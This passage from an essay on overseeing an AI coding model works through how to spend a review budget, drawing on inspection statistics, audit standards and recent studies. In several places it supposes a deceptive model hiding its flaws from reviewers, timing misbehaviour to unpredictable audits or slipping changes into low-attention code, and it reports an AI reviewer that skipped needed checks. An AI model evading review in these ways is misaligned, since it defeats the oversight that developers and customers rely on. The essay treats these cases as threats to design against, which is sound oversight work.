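Blind re-checks can also provide an estimate of how many flaws both reviewers missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, with 6 in common. The second found half of the flaws that the first found, so if the two are independent, the second probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 20. Together they found 16, which leaves about 4. But if both tend to find the easy flaws, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also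 leaves out flaws that neither reviewer can recognise.

Planting known flaws avoids some of that problem, because the developer knows how many there are. The developer should send the same planted flaws past the monitor and the reviewers and count how many both miss. If each misses 14 out of 100 and their misses are independent, both would miss about 2 of the same flaws on average, and the chance of 5 or more would be only about one in twenty.

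Planted flaws can also directly reveal a common cause. In the example where the chance of a common cause is 5%, reviewers would miss about 1 in 10 planted flaws in an ordinary month and about 9 in 10 if the common cause were present. If they catch 9 out of 10, the developer can practically rule out the common cause, and the chance that both methods miss a problem falls from 5% to about 1%.

This works only if the common cause affects planted flaws in the same way as real ones. A disconnected monitor would miss both, but a deceptive model may hide its flaws better than the staff hide theirs. Kim and colleagues advise testing each AI judge on known answers from each model it will judge, so the developer should include real flaws from the coding model's past work. Carlsmith suggests planting mistakes that people can't detect at first and seeing whether AI assistance helps them. Bowkis and colleagues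 propose that one team hide errors in a collection of research papers while another tries to find them, with a record of which errors it misses. Both are proposals, and neither paper reports results.

The people who plant the flaws may also share the reviewers' blind spots. If none of the engineers know that a parent company is allowed to see only its subsidiaries' invoice totals, they won't plant a change that breaks this rule. The sales team, which wrote the rule into the contracts, could suggest such a change.

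## How should an overseer divide a limited budget?

Planting flaws, repeating reviews and hiring auditors all cost money, and the developer still has staff for only 300 reviews a month. The audit risk formula gives the number of reviews that a chosen level of risk requires. It doesn't show whether those reviews are worth the money, or whether spending it on the process would prevent more harm. Manufacturers faced the same problem decades ago, when they had to decide which incoming parts to inspect.

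### When a check pays for itself

The best-known answer comes from W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who lectured on quality control in Japan from 1950. His book *Out of the Crisis* contains an inspection rule, which SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains with worked examples. Let p be the share of parts that are defective, k₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and k₂ the cost of repairing the finished product if a defective part gets into it. Inspecting a part costs k₁. Leaving it uninspected costs k₂ with probability p, or pk₂ on average. Inspection is therefore cheaper when

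p > k₁/k₂.

(The factory has to replace a defective part either way, so that cost cancels out.) If p is the same for every part, the factory should inspect either all of them or none.

In one of Deming's examples, a TV manufacturer paid $0.30 to test each integrated circuit, and a defective circuit cost $30 to fix later. Testing would have saved money if more than 1% of circuits were defective, but only 0.015% were. The company tested all of them anyway, wasting nearly $18 on each TV, which contained 60 circuits. A department store, by contrast, should have checked every transaction. Each check cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so checking would have saved money if more than 0.05% of transactions contained mistakes, and 0.1% did.

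Suppose one of the developer's reviews costs $50, half the price assumed earlier. The lower price favours checking. A reviewer who catches a share d of flaws avoids only that share of the loss, which raises the threshold to k₁/(dk₂).

| Cost of a flaw | Share of flaws the reviewer catches | Flaw rate above which a $50 review pays |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 100% | 2.5% |
| $2,000 | 60% | 4.2% |
| $1 million | 100% | 0.005% |
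| $1 million | 60% | 0.008% |

A review that costs $50 and catches 60% of flaws prevents an average loss of only $12 if 1% of changes are flawed and a typical flaw costs $2,000. If a flaw would cost $1 million, the same review is worth buying even when only one change in 10,000 is flawed, because it prevents an average loss of $60.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule requires a constant flaw rate. Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology for a manufacturer, points out that it assumes continuous monitoring with control charts, which show when a process starts to behave unusually, and that no batch made during such a period reaches the inspector. Papadakis found that inspecting everything had saved money in the factories where the rule called for it. Deming wanted factories to improve until they could stop inspecting everything, but several of these factories still hadn't done so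 after a long time and had to continue indefinitely.

Before Deming's book, *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* had proved a version of the all-or-none result for factories with several production stages. The result holds when each item's quality is independent of the others. If the model tends to repeat a mistake in similar changes, reading a few of them can show whether to read the rest, and the best plan may be to read some but not all.

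Deming's inspector either tests a part or doesn't, whereas a code reviewer can stop after ten minutes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) allows for checks that cost more as they go deeper, because obvious errors come to light first and the rest may take an independent recalculation or an outside expert. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a check should last if the chance of still having missed an error shrinks exponentially with time. Let q be the error rate, κ the average time it takes to find an error that is there, c the cost of missing it and R the cost of repairing it, with all costs in minutes. The best checking time is

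κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R).

When the flaw rate is below q†, no check is worth making. If the developer's hour-long reviews catch 60% of flaws and follow this curve, κ is about 65 minutes. At $50 an hour, a $2,000 flaw costs as much as 40 hours of review, so q† is about 2.7%, ignoring repair costs. With a flaw rate of 4%, an hour-long review would lose money, but a 25-minute review that caught about a third of the flaws would save more than it cost. With a flaw rate of 1%, a review of any length would lose money.

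Lijo concludes from the formula that someone who checks for the best length of time lets errors through at the rate q† until the model's own error rate falls below q†. Until then, a better model saves reviewing time but leaves just as many errors in the finished work. Making errors easier to find lowers κ, which does reduce the number that remain.

Deming (1971) warned against treating the result of such a calculation as final. In *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality*, a speech given in India, he described a plant where the cheapest way to reach the required reliability was for each inspector to handle only 60 items a day. The plant couldn't find enough inspectors, or room for them. His advice in such cases was to "use some dynamite and alter the conditions". After the plant improved its supervision and some physical conditions, the best workload per inspector tripled.

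The developer can lower the cost of a review in a similar way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that review capacity doesn't grow just because AI agents can write more code, and recommends making each claim of correctness easy to challenge. Its author requires every agent to submit its work as a list of changes in a fixed format, which software validates first. If better presentation halved the time the developer's staff needed for the same review, the threshold for a $2,000 flaw would fall from 4.2% to 2.1%.

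The cost of a flaw also depends on whose losses count. Suppose a flaw costs the developer $2,000 and its customers another $8,000. At a flaw rate of 1%, the average review saves the developer $12 but saves everyone together $60, which is more than the review's price. The developer would therefore save money by skipping reviews that are worth doing. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to grow, because the cost of automating work is falling quickly while the cost of verifying it depends on human time. They call work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify the "Runaway Risk Zone", and argue from a theoretical model that companies there will find it profitable to deploy AI unchecked while others bear much of the risk.

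Finally, the rule minimises average cost, so it treats a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 million the same as a certain loss of $10,000. A company that could survive only the smaller loss should be willing to pay more than the rule suggests to avoid the larger one.

### Improving the process or reading more changes

Suppose the developer has $60,000 to spend and 1% of its changes are flawed. If it buys better automatic tests and a better monitor, and these halve the flaw rate over 10,000 changes, they prevent 50 flaws and avoid $100,000 of loss. The same sum would buy 1,200 reviews, or four months of the staff's time. The staff would see about 12 flaws and catch about 7 of them, avoiding $14,400 of loss.

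The improvement does much better because it affects all 10,000 changes. It would break even in the first month if it cut the flaw rate by only 30%. If it halved the rate, it would break even after 6,000 changes, or about 18 days.

However, nobody can know beforehand that an improvement will work, and reviews are a poor way to find out. To have an 80% chance of telling a 1% flaw rate from a 0.5% one, the staff would need to read about 4,700 changes from before the improvement and as many from after it, which is more than two and a half years of reviews. Testing the old and new safeguards on the same planted flaws would give an answer much sooner, at least for the kinds of flaws people think to plant. Even with only a one in five chance of working, the improvement would avoid $20,000 on average. That is more than the reviews would avoid, but neither would be worth $60,000.

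Checking outputs directly can become the better investment if the expensive flaws are concentrated in a few places. Suppose 100 of the month's changes affect logins and payments, 1% of them are flawed, and each such flaw costs $100,000. Reading all 100 costs $5,000 and prevents an average of $60,000 in losses. Improving the whole process is unlikely to match that return.

A cheap, sound checker can also do better. Suppose the small program that checks who owns each invoice costs $20,000 to specify and prove correct, and almost nothing to run. If a tenth of the flaws are invoice leaks, the program blocks about ten leaks a month. Even if each leak would cost only $2,000, the program pays for itself in the first month. It also keeps working when the supplier replaces the model.

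An improvement to the model's behaviour may not last that long. If an update undoes it after two weeks, it avoids only about $47,000, less than it cost. Before paying for one, the developer should ask how soon the supplier plans to change the model. Money spent on the developer's own tests is safer, since a test for missing permission checks is useful whichever model wrote the code.

### Choosing which changes to read

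Deming's rule gives one answer for a whole batch only because it assumes that every item is equally likely to be defective. If the developer can use an AI reviewer to sort changes by risk, staff review may be worth its cost for some changes but not others. In tests by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 caught 55% of wrong changes. If it did as well on a batch of 10,000 changes with a 1% flaw rate, it would flag about 650, and 8.5% of those would be flawed. That is well above the 4.2% threshold, so the staff should read them. Only about 0.5% of the other 9,350 would be flawed, so reading those to catch flaws would not be worth the cost.

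The staff can read only 300 of the flagged changes. Reading those would catch about 15 flaws, worth about $30,000, at a cost of roughly $16,000 including the AI reviews. Reading 300 randomly chosen changes would catch about 2.

How much sorting helps depends on how well it separates good work from bad. *NOVA* (2026), a mathematical study of how AI systems make discoveries, considers a system that generates and ranks many candidates but verifies only some. It concludes that no universal formula can divide effort between generation and verification, because the best split depends on how quickly the chance of being right declines further down the ranking.

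A model can help with the ranking by stating how confident it is. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on six kinds of document work from financial services and measured how much of the output people would have to review to keep remaining errors within 1%. When the models stated no confidence, reviewers had to read everything because they had no way to sort it. When the models cited sources and stated their confidence, reviewers could read 49% and meet the target in 17 of 20 cases. Having the models also check their own work lowered the share to 44%, but the target was met in only 16 cases. On summaries of real company filings, the stated confidence was almost useless. Confidence alone won't solve the developer's problem, because even halving the reading would leave 4,900 changes to review.

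An AI check often costs little compared with the work that its objections cause. *LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) used one AI to inspect mathematical models of materials built by another. With Claude Opus 4.7, the inspector added about $0.25 to each run, and its objections led to about one extra round of training. Giving the inspector tools did not change its price and almost eliminated the extra training. With Kimi K2.5, the tools instead raised the number of extra rounds from 0.2 to 1.6 per run. For the developer, reading 650 flagged changes would cost about $32,000, compared with $1,200 for the AI reviews that flagged them.

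If several kinds of check are available, *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes choosing the set that maximises the chance that at least one of them finds a problem,

1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…,

where s₁ and s₂ are the detection rates of the chosen checks and their total cost stays within the budget. An approximate solution is to buy first the checks with the highest value of −ln(1 − s) per dollar. By this measure, an AI review is worth about 13 times as much per dollar as a human one, even after the developer pays people to investigate its flags. The formula assumes that the checks miss different flaws independently, so it overrates a second check that has the same blind spots as the first.

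Choosing between AI reviewers also costs money, because someone has to establish the right answers independently. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) calculate how few of these answers an overseer needs to buy. In some cases one well-chosen answer would settle the choice, but an overseer who doesn't know which one must expect to buy about half of them, or 50 if there are 99 unresolved items. The developer should therefore set aside part of its budget for measuring its reviewers.

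### Why some reviews should stay random

At a 1% flaw rate, the developer would read no ordinary changes under Deming's rule. But the developer knows the rate is 1% only because someone has been checking. SPC for Excel warns that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is stable. The developer can't rely on flagged changes for this, because their flaw rate is weak evidence of the rate among unflagged changes.

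Suppose the staff read 60 randomly chosen ordinary changes a month and investigate the whole process whenever they find two or more flaws in a month. If 1% of changes are flawed and reviewers catch 60% of flaws, this causes a false alarm in about 5% of months. If the flaw rate jumps to 5%, the staff have a 54% chance of noticing within a month and a 79% chance within two. The reviews cost $3,000 a month, while the extra 400 flaws would cost $800,000 a month. The reviews would be worth having even if such a jump happened only once in many years.

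Factories also adjust how much they sample as results come in. Under one US military standard, inspectors switched to a stricter plan when two out of five consecutive batches failed, and could return to the normal plan after five batches in a row passed. The developer could similarly double its random reviews after a bad month.

Random selection also stops the model from predicting which changes people will read. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* treats predictable audits as equivalent to no audit if the agent is trying to game them. PCAOB audit rules require some unpredictability for a similar reason. An auditor might arrive unannounced or examine amounts normally too small to attract attention. The developer could occasionally have someone review a one-line change to a help page, since a model trying to avoid attention might hide something there.

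Random checks can also deter cheating, as long as cheats have something to lose. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies how an organisation such as a lender should audit applicants who may lie, including when it has the budget for only a few audits. If a lie gains an applicant $1,000 when it succeeds and costs $10,000 when it fails, checking more than one claim in 11 makes lying unprofitable. A model might not respond to such a threat unless its training had penalised it for similar cheating. The developer should therefore count on random reviews to find problems, and treat any deterrence as a bonus.

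*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in an economic model where AI systems divert resources from their owners' purposes. In the model, an owner should always buy some verification, because the first small amount has a benefit and costs almost nothing. But that near-zero cost is an assumption that doesn't fit code review well. The better argument for random reviews is that they measure the flaw rate, which every other budget decision depends on.

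Each random review can test both the change and the monitor. Auditors may do something similar with what the PCAOB calls a dual-purpose test, which uses one transaction to test both the amount and the control that should have caught an error. After judging a change, the developer's reviewer could look up whether the monitor examined it, and with what result. The staff should also sort the changes into groups, such as one for each team, and draw some from every group. The PCAOB notes that sampling from groups of similar items can reduce the number an auditor needs. Drawing from every group would also guard against a repeat of Devonport, where every test bottle came from the same shelf.

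### When old evidence expires

When the developer switches to a new model, evidence about the old model's flaw rate and whether it tended to cheat becomes worthless. In AISI's simulated attacks, some new models behaved much better than their predecessors and others much worse. A proof about the invoice guard still holds, because it never depended on the model. Evidence about the monitor and the reviewers only partly holds, since they may be worse at recognising the new model's mistakes.

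Changes to anything else the evidence depends on can have the same effect. Before reusing an earlier test of a control, auditors following PCAOB standards must consider whether the control or the key people running it have changed, and whether the account has a history of errors. The developer should likewise consider whether the model has new instructions or tools, and whether the engineer who handled the monitor's alarms has left. Using the model for a new kind of work can also make old evidence irrelevant, even if the model hasn't changed.

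If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that an old control risk of 10% still applies, and otherwise assumes 100%, the average is 55%. The developer would then need 239 flawless reviews instead of 69. Introducing the new version gradually would be cheaper and safer. Suppose the new version writes 500 of the month's changes and the old version writes the rest. If reviewers notice every flaw, 225 flawless reviews would be enough for a batch that small, even with no process evidence for the new version. The old version's changes need another 69, and the staff can just manage the total of 294. The trial would also show, at 95% confidence, that the new version's flaw rate is below about 1.3%.

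Trusting out-of-date evidence tends to waste more time than being too cautious. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes an average of 5 minutes. A worker who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses 33.5 minutes per task once the missed errors come to light, compared with 7 minutes for a worker who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are.

Lijo also tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked business briefs containing nine figures. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. The reviewer nearly always checked everything or nothing, switching close to that threshold. When the true rate was 30% but the instructions gave it as 3%, the reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs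 went out with a wrong figure, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Telling the reviewer to treat the 3% rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 briefs, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

This was a small experiment with one model, but it suggests that an outdated flaw rate can disable the output checks too. The developer should probably leave the coding model's past record out of the AI reviewer's instructions and tell the reviewer how much to check.

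### Deciding what to do with each kind of work

The table applies five conditions to the developer's work: the cost and soundness of the available check, the severity of a flaw, whether the developer can undo the harm, whether someone has tested the model on similar tasks, and whether the process is stable.

| Work | Check | Severity | Can the harm be undone? | Like tested tasks? | Stable process? | Decision |
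|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the invoice page | Costly, not sound | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rely on process evidence and review a few changes at random |
| Requests for customers' invoices | Cheap and sound | High | No | Either | Either | Check every request with the guard program |
| Login and payment code | Costly, not sound | High | Partly | Yes | Yes | Review every change and keep testing the safeguards |
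| Ordinary changes after a model update | Costly, not sound | Moderate | Yes | Yes | No | Try the new version on a small batch and review much of it |
| Code in an in-house language | Costly, not sound | Moderate | Yes | No | Yes | Assume a control risk of 100% until someone has tested the model on it |
| Permanent deletion of customer records | Costly, not sound | High | No | No | Yes | Don't let the model do it |

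The developer should look for a cheap, sound check first, because finding one makes most of the other conditions irrelevant. Severity and reversibility together determine the cost of a flaw. If undoing a change prevents 95% of the usual harm, a $2,000 flaw costs only $100, and a $50 review is worth its price only if more than half of the changes are flawed. Someone has to notice the problem in time, so this saving applies to a broken page layout but not to a leak that nobody sees.

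In the last row, neither kind of evidence is good enough. An auditor in that position can decline to give an opinion on the accounts (a "disclaimer of opinion"). If the problem affects only part of the accounts, the auditor may be able to approve the rest and state the exception. Similarly, a developer can withhold the model from the work altogether or restrict what it may do.

Suppose a model can write a deletion program that would otherwise take $400 of an engineer's time, and a flaw in the program would cost $1 million. The saving justifies the risk only if fewer than one such program in 2,500 is flawed. Under the rule of three, showing this would take about 7,500 reviews that find no flaws, at a total cost of $375,000. Refusing to let the model write these programs is cheaper unless the developer needs hundreds of them.

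A restriction may preserve most of the saving. The model could write the program and an engineer could run it on a copy of the records first. Or the system could hide deleted records for 30 days before erasing them, which would make most mistakes reversible. If this cut the cost of a mistake from $1 million to $2,000, the $400 saving would justify a flaw rate of up to 20%, and the developer could let the model do the work.
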